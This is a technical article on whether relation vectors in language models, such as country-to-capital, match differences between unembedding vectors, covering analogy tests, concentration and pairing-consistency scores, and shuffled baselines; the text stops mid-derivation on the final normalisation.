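# Testing whether relation vectors act as displacements in a language model's unembedding space

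## Relation vectors, unembedding vectors and the displacement hypothesis

A relation vector is a vector extracted from inside a language model that represents a relation between words, such as the relation between a country and its capital. Adding it to the model's internal state is sometimes enough to change the output from one word to the related word. For example, a model about to produce "Poland" produces "Warsaw" instead, and the same vector changes "China" to "Beijing". The displacement hypothesis is one explanation of why this works. A language model has an output vector, or unembedding vector, for every entry in its vocabulary, and the hypothesis is that the relation vector is the difference between the second word's output vector and the first's. If so, the steps from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing should point in roughly the same direction as each other and as the relation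 vector. The usual check is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, which is easy to compute but harder to interpret as evidence about the model's computation.

### From prompt to prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding vector. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives 30,000 to 130,000 tokens as the typical size of a vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers as the range of vector lengths. From then on the model holds one vector per token position, the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information over from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Both revise the hidden state by adding to it, so that after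 layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feedforward output.

The prediction comes from the last position, which belongs to "is". The hidden state there starts as the embedding vector of "is", which contains no information about Poland. Attention has to bring information about Poland to that position before any vector could turn Poland into Warsaw there.

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which mainly means rescaling it to a standard size. Call the result h\*. Every token w also has a second learned vector, its unembedding vector u(w), and the dot product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add up) is the token's score, or logit:

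logit(w) = u(w) · h\*

A function named softmax then exponentiates all the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Dividing by a common total leaves ratios alone, so the contest between two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits:

log [ p(Warsaw) / p(Poland) ] = ( u(Warsaw) − u(Poland) ) · h\*

The vector in brackets on the right is the pair's difference vector, the target's vector (Warsaw) minus the source's (Poland). Much of the displacement hypothesis's appeal comes from this equation, which implies that moving h\* along the difference vector raises Warsaw's score relative to Poland's more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

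This holds only for h\*, though, and researchers usually take relation vectors from earlier layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding vectors directly to intermediate hidden states, on two models of 32 billion parameters. It recovered almost nothing of the eventual prediction until the final phase of processing, which took up about the last fifth of the layers across their eight models. A fitted map that first realigned the hidden state did far better, ranking the eventual token first at roughly 20% of positions from the first layer on. The information was therefore present early, but not in the directions of the unembedding vectors. A relation vector from a middle layer could be misaligned with them in the same way.

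The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / ( |a| |b| )

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0. The measure does not depend on the vectors' lengths, which is convenient for comparing directions but causes a problem discussed below.

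### Two vectors for every token

A token's embedding and unembedding vectors have different functions, but in a tied model they are the same vector, because one matrix is used for both. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Gemma are tied, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. Models in the same family can differ. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models.

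Lopardo and colleagues also measured the cosine between each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in untied models, which learn the two separately. The mean over tokens was 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so on average a token's two vectors are about as close as two random directions. Guha plotted the same comparison for several untied models and also found the pairs largely orthogonal.

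The two matrices appear to share some structure despite the near-zero cosine between them. When Lopardo and colleagues rotated one matrix onto the other, the mean cosine rose to 0.440 for OLMo and 0.456 for Pythia. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.574 and 0.518, respectively. Some of the rise may come from the fitting itself, since a map with millions of free parameters will produce some match between almost any two matrices. But a good part of it is presumably real, in which case the near-zero cosine mostly reflects related layouts in different coordinates.

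Anyone testing the displacement hypothesis on an untied model therefore has to use one set of vectors throughout. If e(Poland) is the embedding vector, the dot product of the mixed difference u(Warsaw) − e(Poland) with h\* is not a difference of logits, so the formula above does not apply. Mixed differences can also make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. If the unembedding vectors as a group are offset from the embedding vectors, every mixed difference contains that offset, so the one for Poland and Warsaw is partly parallel even to the one for an unrelated pair such as cheese and Tuesday. Tied models avoid this problem, but because they share one set of vectors, it is unclear whether a match is with the input side or the output side. The shared vectors are closer to the output side in OLMo-1B, where, after linear alignment, the tied version had a mean cosine of 0.719 with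 the untied version's unembedding vectors and 0.525 with its embedding vectors.

The idea of a constant offset between related words began with input vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took the input weights of a small recurrent language model and answered questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and finding the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. With their best vectors, they answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), which introduced word2vec, gives the example Paris − France + Italy = Rome. It also contains a relation vector in the sense used here, the average of the differences of ten example pairs, which raised accuracy by about ten percentage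 points over using a single pair. One flaw of the analogy test is that the word2vec search excludes the question's own words from the possible answers. Even solid success with input vectors would not show that the same method works with a transformer's unembedding vectors, because dozens of layers separate the two.

### Four ways to obtain a relation vector

The oldest method for estimating a relation vector is still used, now with unembedding vectors. For the relation between countries and their capitals, it computes u(target) − u(source) for each pair in a list and averages the results. The average is not independent evidence about those pairs, because each one contributed to it. For example, ten difference vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have no common direction, yet each has a cosine of 0.32 with their mean.

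The second recipe captures a vector that the model itself adds during a run. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT2-Medium a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. They applied the unembedding vectors layer by layer and found that "Poland" ranked first at layer 18 and "Warsaw" ranked first at the end of layer 19. They traced the switch to the output of layer 19's feedforward part. When they substituted that output for feedforward outputs in unrelated prompts, it promoted other capitals with mixed success. GPT-2 is a tied model, so the input-or-output ambiguity applies here.

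One can also average whole hidden states. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with many prompts that demonstrate a task through example pairs, averaging the hidden states at the last token of each prompt at a chosen layer. The mean contains the relation and anything else the prompts have in common, including their format.

Todd and colleagues then built the function vector, which uses only selected attention heads. An attention part consists of many such heads, each of which gathers information from other positions and adds its own output to the hidden state. The researchers ran the model on prompts with scrambled example answers, replaced one head's output with that head's average over intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They kept the heads with the largest average effect over all tasks (ten of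 them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Papers do not always distinguish function vectors from averaged last-token activations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares its method with "Function Vector" tasks but uses the averaged activations as the baseline, and its appendix warns that this is not Todd and colleagues' estimator.

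Only the first recipe builds its vector from unembedding vectors. The other three take theirs from the model's activity, so a match with a difference vector is more informative. The captured feedforward output is a partial exception, because Merullo and colleagues used the unembedding vectors to choose which output to save. They chose the one that put "Warsaw" ahead of "Poland". That choice alone makes a positive cosine with the Poland pair's difference vector likely, so pairs for other countries are a fairer test.

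### Three claims about one vector

"The relation is a displacement in unembedding space" can mean at least three things. The weakest is the shared-direction claim, which says that u(Warsaw) − u(Poland) points in roughly the same direction as u(Rome) − u(Italy), u(Beijing) − u(China) and the differences for the other pairs in the list. Anyone with the model's weights can check this without running a prompt, because the claim is only about the unembedding vectors learned in training. Confirming it therefore does not show whether the model uses that direction when someone asks about Poland.

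The vector-match claim concerns a relation vector r that comes from the model's activity rather than from averaging difference vectors, such as the feedforward output captured on the Poland prompt. The claim is that r points the same way as u(Warsaw) − u(Poland), and also the same way as the difference vectors of countries that were not used to produce r. This could be false even if all the difference vectors are parallel. The model could store each capital as a separate fact, in which case the vector captured on the Poland prompt would be a vector for Warsaw, with no particular relevance to Beijing. Or r could be a signal in a middle layer that later layers convert into a capital, and such a signal need not resemble any difference between unembedding vectors. Todd and colleagues suspect that function vectors, whose effect drops sharply when they are added at late layers, work this way.

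The model adds r to a hidden state, but it uses an unembedding vector only to take a dot product with a hidden state. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a displacement and a readout vector are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. They respond differently to a change of coordinates, and the cosine between them is meaningful only with an extra assumption about how to measure angles. That assumption may be reasonable, but reporting the cosine does not establish it.

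The addition claim, that the model produces "Warsaw" by adding r to a representation of Poland, is the strongest of the three. For it to be true, the hidden state at the last position must represent Poland at some layer. The model must then add a vector that is nearly the same for every country. The sum must lead to "Warsaw", and the model must fail to give that answer if the addition does not take place.

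r can match the difference vectors well even if every one of these conditions fails. The simplest problem is that r may be too short. Suppose Poland's logit is 8 higher than Warsaw's, and adding r to h\* shifts the difference by 3 in Warsaw's favor. Poland still leads by 5, even if the cosine between r and the difference vector is 1. A match with the Poland pair alone can also arise without any displacement. If the two unembedding vectors have equal length and are orthogonal, u(Warsaw) has a cosine of 0.71 with u(Warsaw) − u(Poland), so a layer that had looked up Warsaw as an isolated fact and written it into the hidden state would score well. Checking r against other countries guards against that case, but it does not show that the hidden state represented Poland when r was added, or that the model would have missed the answer without r. Testing these causal claims requires an intervention,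 which means changing a hidden state during a run and observing how the output changes.

Park and colleagues similarly split up the broader idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes their three parts: all pairs for a concept belong to a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles, but the survey points out that the proof covers only the last layer, because it defines the model as a softmax over dot products with unembedding vectors. Their third part, the intervention claim, is also weaker than the addition claim, because it requires only that an experimenter can turn Poland into Warsaw by adding a vector. The addition claim requires the model to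 do so unaided, on an ordinary prompt.

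## Measuring whether difference vectors share a direction

The traditional way to test whether difference vectors share a direction is to use analogies such as Paris − France + Italy = Rome. Accuracy on these analogies depends heavily on things other than direction, and can be high even when the difference vectors are far from parallel. Measuring the cosine similarity between difference vectors is more direct, but the result means little without a baseline, and choosing the baseline is the hardest part.

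### What analogy accuracy measures

Write s₁ and t₁ for the vectors of Poland and Warsaw, s₂ and t₂ for those of China and Beijing, and d₁ = t₁ − s₁ and d₂ = t₂ − s₂ for the two difference vectors. The test computes s₂ + d₁ and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it. Since t₂ = s₂ + d₂, the numerator of Beijing's cosine splits into three dot products:

(s₂ + d₁) · t₂ = s₂ · t₂ + d₁ · d₂ + d₁ · s₂

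Only d₁ · d₂ compares the two difference vectors. The product s₂ · t₂ is large whenever China and Beijing have similar vectors, and d₁ · s₂ does not involve Beijing.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) averaged each product over many questions, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The word pairs came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. The relations are divided equally into inflections (a noun and its plural), derivations (a word with and without a prefix or suffix), encyclopedic relations (a country and its capital, an animal and its sound) and lexicographic relations (synonyms, antonyms). The similarity within the pair, s₂ · t₂, was large and positive. The product of the difference vectors was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than s₂ · t₂.

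Suppose all four word vectors have length 1, each source has a cosine of 0.6 with its target, and the two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. Each difference vector then has a squared length of 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, so d₁ · d₂ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The dot product of "China + Warsaw − Poland" with Beijing is 0.6 + 0.16 + d₁ · s₂, or 0.76 + d₁ · s₂, while its dot product with China is 1 + d₁ · s₂. The result is therefore closer to China than to Beijing. When the word vectors have length 1 and the difference vectors have equal length, the target scores higher than the source only if the cosine between the difference vectors is above 0.5, however similar the source and target are. Fournier and colleagues measured that cosine in six sets of word vectors, and the highest average they found for any of the four groups of relations was 0.357.

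The standard test avoids this outcome by excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this exclusion for word2vec vectors and found that the nearest neighbour was the second pair's source in 93% of cases and the first pair's target in another 5%. In Fournier and colleagues' test, accuracy on inflections fell from 0.686 to 0.099 when the search could return the question's own words.

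Linzen also tested how well analogy questions can be answered without adding the difference vector. Returning the nearest neighbour of the source word, which ignores the first pair, answered 70% of the plural questions correctly. Subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it still answered 45% correctly. Apparently "bananas" is so close to "banana" that it remains the best available answer after a step in almost any direction. Plurals were the extreme case. Over all 14 categories, the full method scored 0.60 and the nearest-neighbour baseline about 0.24, so the difference vectors did contribute something. But accuracy was a poor guide to how much they contributed. Of the three sets of vectors Linzen compared, the least accurate (0.53) beat the baseline by the most (0.42).

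Reversing the questions provides a further check, because it reverses every difference vector but leaves the cosines between them unchanged. A test of parallelism should therefore give the same result in both directions, but accuracy fell by 0.11 on average when the questions were reversed. It dropped from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals, and from 0.69 to 0.17 for US cities and their states. These changes correlated with those in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72 across categories), which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from how many other vectors lie close to the answer.

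Vectors from large language models have much the same problems. Guha computed king − man + woman with a decoder model's embedding vectors and removed tokens containing the input words. "Queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but was not the nearest. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran analogies on hidden states of Llama-2-7b. They chose answers only from the words of the task and reached 47% accuracy. Wrong answers on grammatical tasks were often one of the input words.

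Choosing the word x for which x − s₂ has the highest cosine with d₁ removes similarity within the pair from the test. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, compared this rule with the standard one on BATS, using a large model's final hidden state for a single word as that word's vector. With this rule, accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for word2vec, from 0.41 to 0.23 for OpenAI's ADA-002 and from 0.050 to 0.002 for Llama 3. The test is very strict, because the right target must rank first among up to 80,000 words, and every other capital lies in roughly the same direction from China as Beijing does. The target can fail to rank first even if the difference vectors of true pairs are much more parallel than chance would make them.

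### Concentration and the average direction

The offset concentration score, which Fournier and colleagues proposed, drops the search for a nearest word. Take N pairs, rescale each difference vector to length 1, call the results o₁ to o_N, and average the cosines between different ones:

C = Σ o_i · o_j / ( N(N − 1) ), summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

C is 1 if all the difference vectors are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles to one another. Rescaling gives every pair equal weight, so a few unusually long difference vectors cannot dominate the score.

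Many researchers instead average the difference vectors and report how well the individual pairs align with the average. This gives a larger number for the same data. Let m be the sum of the o_i, rescaled to length 1. The mean cosine between m and the individual o_i is M = |Σ o_i| / N. The squared length of Σ o_i consists of N products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of different vectors, which average C. Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives

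M = √( 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) C )

If C is 0, M is 1/√N, which is 0.5 for four pairs and 0.14 for fifty. That score comes entirely from each pair's own contribution to the average.

As the number of pairs grows, this contribution shrinks and M approaches √C, which is still well above C when C is small. A concentration of 0.20 over 50 pairs gives M = 0.46. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, reported mean similarities between 0.42 and 0.47 for three kinds of word vectors on BATS. If every relation had 50 pairs and the same concentration, these means would correspond to concentrations of only about 0.16 to 0.20.

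Leaving one pair out removes the self-contribution. For Poland and Warsaw, we average the difference vectors of the other N − 1 pairs and take the cosine between that average and Warsaw − Poland, then repeat this for every pair. Difference vectors at right angles to each other now score 0. The result is still not on the same scale as C, because averaging many vectors cancels much of what is peculiar to each. If any two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.20, the leave-one-out score with 50 pairs is about 0.43. This increase is legitimate, because the average estimates the common direction better than any single pair does, but it means that a leave-one-out score from one paper can't be compared with a concentration from another.

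Leaving out one pair is also not enough if its words appear in other pairs. Suppose the list contains Chicago → Illinois and Springfield → Illinois, and the three words have orthogonal vectors of equal length. The two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.5 only because both contain the vector for Illinois. If a word is instead the target of one pair and the source of another, the cosine is −0.5. The problem is worse for symmetric relations because, as Feucht and colleagues point out, a fixed displacement for "opposite" would have to take "possible" to "impossible" and also "impossible" to "possible". If a list contains both orders, those two difference vectors have a cosine of exactly −1. The safest approach is to use each word once, or at least to leave out every pair that shares a word with the one under test.

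### Clusters without a relation

Concentration can be high even if the paired words are unrelated. Suppose the vectors of countries scatter around one centre and the vectors of capitals around another. The squared distance between the centres is 1, and each word has its own independent scatter of squared length 1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, independent components are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add. Each difference vector is the step between the centres, plus the target's scatter, minus the source's, so its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Two difference vectors share only the step between the centres, so their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 1/3.

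The cosines in this example are 1/3, which would be high for real word vectors, even though nothing connects Poland with Warsaw rather than with Beijing. Reassigning the capitals at random leaves the cosines at 1/3. Adding the step from the countries' centre to the capitals' centre to Poland's vector gives a point in the region of the capitals, but that point is no closer to Warsaw than to any other capital.

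Fournier and colleagues' second measure, the pairing consistency score, deals with this by using reassigned pairs as the baseline:

1. Compute the cosine between every two difference vectors of the true pairs. With 50 pairs there are 1,225 such cosines.
2. Keep the sources where they are and permute the targets, so that no source keeps its own target. Compute the new difference vectors and all the cosines between them.
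3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from step 1 is higher than a randomly chosen cosine from step 2, counting ties as one half. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, a common measure of how well a number separates two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new permutations (Fournier and colleagues used 50) and average the results.

If cos(O) is the set of cosines for the true difference vectors and cos(O′_k) is the set for the k-th of K permutations, then

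pairing consistency = (1/K) Σ_k AUC( cos(O), cos(O′_k) )

A score of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. A score of 0.5, which the two clusters above have, means the two sets are indistinguishable. A score below 0.5 means the true difference vectors are systematically less parallel than the shuffled ones.

We can now add a component that each country shares with its own capital, such as one for Polishness. It also has a squared length of 1 and is independent between pairs. In a true pair, this component cancels in the subtraction, so the difference vectors don't change and their cosines stay at 1/3. In a shuffled pair such as Poland and Beijing, the Polish and Chinese components both remain. They raise the squared length of the difference vector to 5, while the common step still contributes 1 to the dot product, so the cosines drop to about 1/5. In a high-dimensional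 space, the individual cosines would lie close to these two values, and pairing consistency would be close to 1.

Concentration is the same in both versions of the example, but a fixed displacement is useful only in the second. There, adding the step between the centres to Poland's vector gives a point at squared distance 2 from Warsaw and 4 from Beijing, whereas both squared distances were 2 in the first version. The step is still the same one from countries to capitals, but Poland's own vector now determines which capital is nearest. High pairing consistency therefore doesn't require a direction with a more specific meaning than "from countries to capitals", though it does require paired words to resemble each other in other respects. Consistent with this, Fournier and colleagues found that the relations with greater similarity within pairs also had higher pairing consistency.

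But similarity within pairs cannot produce a high score by itself. If the two centres coincide and only the shared component remains, the difference vectors of both true and shuffled pairs have cosines near 0, and pairing consistency is about 0.5. The standard analogy test would still succeed, because each country's nearest neighbour would be its capital.

### Results for word2vec and GPT-2

Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to the Google News vectors, then built artificial relations from the same words to see how much concentration arises without any true pairs. One kind shuffled the targets within a relation. Another paired the sources of one relation with the targets of a different relation from the same group, as if matching countries with animal sounds. The table gives averages over the ten relations in each group.

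| Relations | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled targets | Concentration, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

The encyclopedic relations, which include capitals, have the second-highest concentration, 0.198, but shuffling the targets lowers it by only 0.028. Mismatched categories score higher than the true ones, and pairing the encyclopedic targets with random source words also gives a higher concentration, 0.204. When both words of every pair were random, concentration was 0.000, so the vectors have no general tendency to produce parallel differences. The concentration of encyclopedic relations seems to come mostly from targets that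 occupy a compact region of the space. In the cluster example, the cosine is D / (D + 2), where D is the squared distance between the centres, so it rises as the two categories get further apart. This is probably why countries and animal sounds can look more regular than countries and capitals.

For inflections, by contrast, shuffling removes well over half of the concentration, and a cosine between two true difference vectors is higher than a shuffled one about 85% of the time. For encyclopedic relations, it is higher 56% of the time, which is above chance but far from the parallel vectors that the Paris and Rome example suggests.

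The result most relevant to the displacement hypothesis comes from GPT-2, whose static token vectors Fournier and colleagues treated as word embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so these are also its unembedding vectors. On encyclopedic relations the concentration was 0.071 and the pairing consistency 0.513, so the true pairs were barely distinguishable from shuffled ones. Inflections scored 0.097 and 0.651, and derivations scored highest, at 0.270 and 0.732. The encyclopedic figures are averages over ten relations, and country and capital could score better than the rest. Still, encyclopedic relations are the kind people most often use to illustrate the hypothesis, and they scored poorly in the same family of models where Merullo and colleagues captured a vector that promoted capitals.

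Difference vectors can share a useful component even when their concentration is low. Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, examined 19 sets of word vectors on BATS and found mean cosines between difference vectors of only 0.05 to 0.11. Fournier and colleagues' word2vec results are higher, averaging 0.17 over the four groups, perhaps because Kennedy and colleagues kept several targets per source where BATS lists them. Kennedy and colleagues then fitted a plane that separates sources from targets and used the direction perpendicular to it as the relation vector. On the Google News vectors, this method, which also used a classifier to recognise likely targets, had an F1 score (a combined measure of how many correct targets it found and how highly it ranked them) of 0.58, against 0.35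 for adding the mean difference vector. It beat the alternatives on all 19 sets, and its direction still gave the best results after they removed the classifiers from all the methods. These results would be expected if sources and targets form two clusters and each source resembles its own target, because the step between the clusters can help find targets even if it is a small part of every difference vector.

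### Choosing a baseline

Random vectors are the simplest baseline, but they are a weaker one than shuffled targets and can make the same cosine look much more significant. In n dimensions, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for n = 4,096. By that baseline, a concentration of 0.07 would be more than four standard deviations above zero, but GPT-2's concentration of 0.071 on encyclopedic relations came with a pairing consistency close to chance.

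*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses two baselines for the displacement from a human-written passage to one written by a language model. The first is the random-vector reference, in 768 dimensions. The second randomly flips the signs of the displacements, keeping their positions and lengths, to test whether they consistently point from human to machine. This second baseline suits a study of whether machine-written text as a whole lies in a particular direction from human text. It would not suit a study of capitals, because the two clusters without a relation would pass the test easily, with random sign flips lowering their mean cosine from 1/3 to about 0.

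A third option is to scramble the entries of each vector. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) computes a parallelism score for hidden representations and compares it with the score after randomly permuting the vector entries, separately for each of eight experimental conditions. The permutation preserves the set of values but removes any direction the conditions share. Doing this to each difference vector in the cluster example would again reduce the mean cosine to about 0. Of these options, only shuffling the targets leaves the two clusters intact and so separates the effect of the clusters from the effect of the pairing.

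Even so, shuffling changes the lengths of the difference vectors as well as the pairing. In the example with the shared component, shuffled difference vectors have a squared length of 5 and true ones have 3. The shuffled pairs have a lower cosine entirely because of this extra length, since the common step is the same size in both. One could instead compare each true pair with a wrong pair whose words are equally far apart, such as Poland and another capital whose vector is as close to Poland's as Warsaw's is. In the example, such pairs would have a cosine of 1/3, the same as the true pairs.

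The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared leftover geometric structure between families of models, and only about 9% of the raw overlap remained against a baseline matched for the size of the displacements. For related words, neither baseline is the single correct one, because they test different things. Ordinary shuffling tests whether the true pairing can be recovered from the geometry, which is necessary for a displacement to reach Warsaw rather than Beijing. Matching for length tests whether the differences between true pairs point along the common direction more than the pairs' closeness alone would explain.

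Another limitation of pairing consistency is that it depends only on the order of the cosines. If all the true cosines were 0.31 and all the shuffled ones 0.30, the score would be 1, so it needs to appear alongside the two concentrations. The 1,225 cosines are also not independent observations, because each difference vector is used in 49 of them. A sounder significance test treats the whole list as one observation. It computes the concentration of the true pairs and counts how many of several thousand shuffled lists have a concentration at least as high.

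Tests that train a classifier or fit a map need mismatched pairs for the same reason. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2016), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, trained classifiers to recognise relations between words from their difference vectors. Accuracy was high when every test pair belonged to one of the relations, but poor when the test included random pairs. The classifiers could distinguish plurals from past tenses but could not reliably distinguish related words from unrelated ones. Adding artificial negative examples to the training data improved the results substantially.

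Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, included mismatched pairs in the fit. They extended BATS to 100 or more pairs per relation and treated every other combination of a source and a target as unrelated. They then looked for a matrix that maps the joined vectors of related pairs as close to zero as possible while keeping those of unrelated pairs at least 1 away from zero. The error was 0 for inflections and derivations in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, around 0.46 for encyclopedic relations, and between 0.81 and 0.92 for lexicographic ones.

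The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. The derivational lists averaged 125 pairs, and even the smallest of the three spaces has 300 dimensions, so such a matrix can send almost any one-to-one list to zero, including a list of arbitrarily paired words. Relations in which sources and targets have several partners are harder to fit, for a reason that has little to do with meaning. If (s₁, t₁), (s₁, t₂) and (s₂, t₁) are all related, a linear map that sends their joined vectors to zero must also send (s₂, t₂) to zero, even if that pair is unrelated. Running the same fit on shuffled lists with the same pattern of partners, or scoring it on pairs left out of the fit, would show how much of the difference between morphology and meaning is real.

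### Tests on the unembedding vectors of larger models

Unlike older word vectors, a large model's unembedding vectors belong to tokens, and many words consist of several tokens. Averaging the vectors of a word's tokens can create an artificial relation. Suppose "quickly" and similar adverbs split into the adjective and a token for "ly", and that all these tokens have orthogonal vectors of equal length. The difference vector from "quick" to "quickly" is then half of u(ly) − u(quick). Any two such difference vectors have a cosine of 1/2, because both contain u(ly). Shuffling the pairs lowers the cosine to about 1/6, so tokenisation alone also brings pairing consistency close to 1. Restricting the list to single-token words avoids this but removes many pairs.

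Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested the relation between parts and wholes, such as wheel and car, in the embedding and unembedding vectors of Llama 2 7B. They adapted a leave-one-out test from Park and colleagues, who had used only 13 part-whole pairs, and applied it to 1,742. They first whitened the vectors (a change of coordinates that removes correlations between their entries). Then, for each pair, they averaged the difference vectors of the other pairs and took the dot product of that average with the left-out pair's difference vector. In the unembedding space, 69% of the pairs had a positive dot product, but only 13% exceeded the highest value among randomly selected pairs. The results for the embedding vectors were similar, at 72% and 10%.

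Random pairs are a lenient baseline here. If names of parts tend to lie in one region and names of whole objects in another, most part-whole pairs will have a positive dot product with the average even if wheels have no special connection to cars. So we can't conclude from the 69% that the vectors encode which part belongs to which whole. The 13% is more informative because it is low even though the comparison favoured the hypothesis. When the tokeniser split a word, Proietti and Lenci averaged its pieces, which they acknowledged would add some noise.

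Proietti and Lenci then looked for a separate direction within each of four classes (vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds), using the unembedding vectors of the chat version of the model. Pairs aligned well with the direction for their own class, with average dot products of 32 to 44, but hardly at all with the directions for other classes, with averages of −2 to 9. They concluded that the model represents parts of vehicles and parts of mammals linearly but has no general direction for parts.

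The lack of a general direction seems well supported, but the strong alignment within classes is less secure because the pairs in a class share many of their words. The 51 vehicle pairs use only seven vehicles, so each vehicle appears in about seven pairs. When the test leaves out one car pair, around six others that contain the vector for "car" stay in the average. If all the word vectors were orthogonal and of equal length, this repetition alone would give each pair a cosine of about 0.2 with the average of the rest of its class, and about 0 with the averages for other classes, which use different wholes. High values within classes and low values between them could therefore arise without any direction for "part of a vehicle". Shuffling the parts among the vehicles would preserve the repetition and show whether the true pairs align any better. Leaving out every pair that has the same vehicle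 as the one being tested would remove the repetition.

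## Comparing a relation vector with the difference between source and target

Difference vectors come from the weights alone, so testing the vector-match claim also requires a relation vector r from the model's activity. If the claim is right, r should point in the same direction as u(target) − u(source). The cosine between the two is easy to compute, but it is harder to choose the right vectors to compare and to rule out other reasons for a high cosine.

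### The procedure

For countries and capitals, the test goes as follows:

1. List pairs in which both words are single tokens, and use each word only once.
2. Run the model on a prompt for each pair and keep the pairs for which it ranks the right capital first.
3. Split these pairs at random into an extraction set and a held-out set.
4. Compute r from prompts about the extraction pairs only, and note the layer it comes from.
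5. For each held-out pair, compute the cosine and the dot product of r with u(target) − u(source).
6. Repeat this for other relations and layers, and report the full distribution of cosines for each.

The filter in step 2 is common practice. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly. A vector averaged over failures may not represent the relation. But the filter probably favours well-known countries, so the results should include the number of excluded pairs.

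Holding pairs out matters most when someone has selected r for its effect, as Merullo and colleagues did with their feedforward output. A formula from Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, shows how far such a selection carries over to other pairs. Write d₁ for the Poland pair's difference vector and d₂ for the China pair's, and suppose r · d₁ = k. Averaged over all vectors of a given length that satisfy this condition,

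r · d₂ = k (d₁ · d₂) / |d₁|²

Let d₁ be the unembedding of Warsaw minus that of Poland, and d₂ the unembedding of Beijing minus that of China. The ratio (d₁ · d₂) / |d₁|² is called the coupling coefficient. If d₁ and d₂ have equal length and a cosine of 0.2, the coefficient is 0.2, so an otherwise arbitrary vector that raises Warsaw over Poland by 5 logits would raise Beijing over China by 1 logit on average. If a vector was selected because it raises Warsaw over Poland, its score on the held-out pair has to exceed this average before it is evidence of anything beyond the selection.

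Picking the best-scoring layer can also bias the result, so it's safer to choose the layer using the extraction pairs or to report every layer. The full distribution of cosines is worth reporting because a mean of 0.2 could come from a few pairs with very high cosines and many near 0. If a single displacement held for the whole relation, the cosines would be similar across pairs.

### Allowing for the final normalisation

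The model adds r to the hidden state h before the final normalisation, while the unembedding vectors apply after it. In the Llama family and many other recent models, the normalisation divides h by the root mean square of its entries, ρ, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If g is the list of gains and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, then

logit(target) − logit(source) = (u(target) − u(source)) · (g ⊙ h) / ρ = (g ⊙ (u(target) − u(source))) · h / ρ

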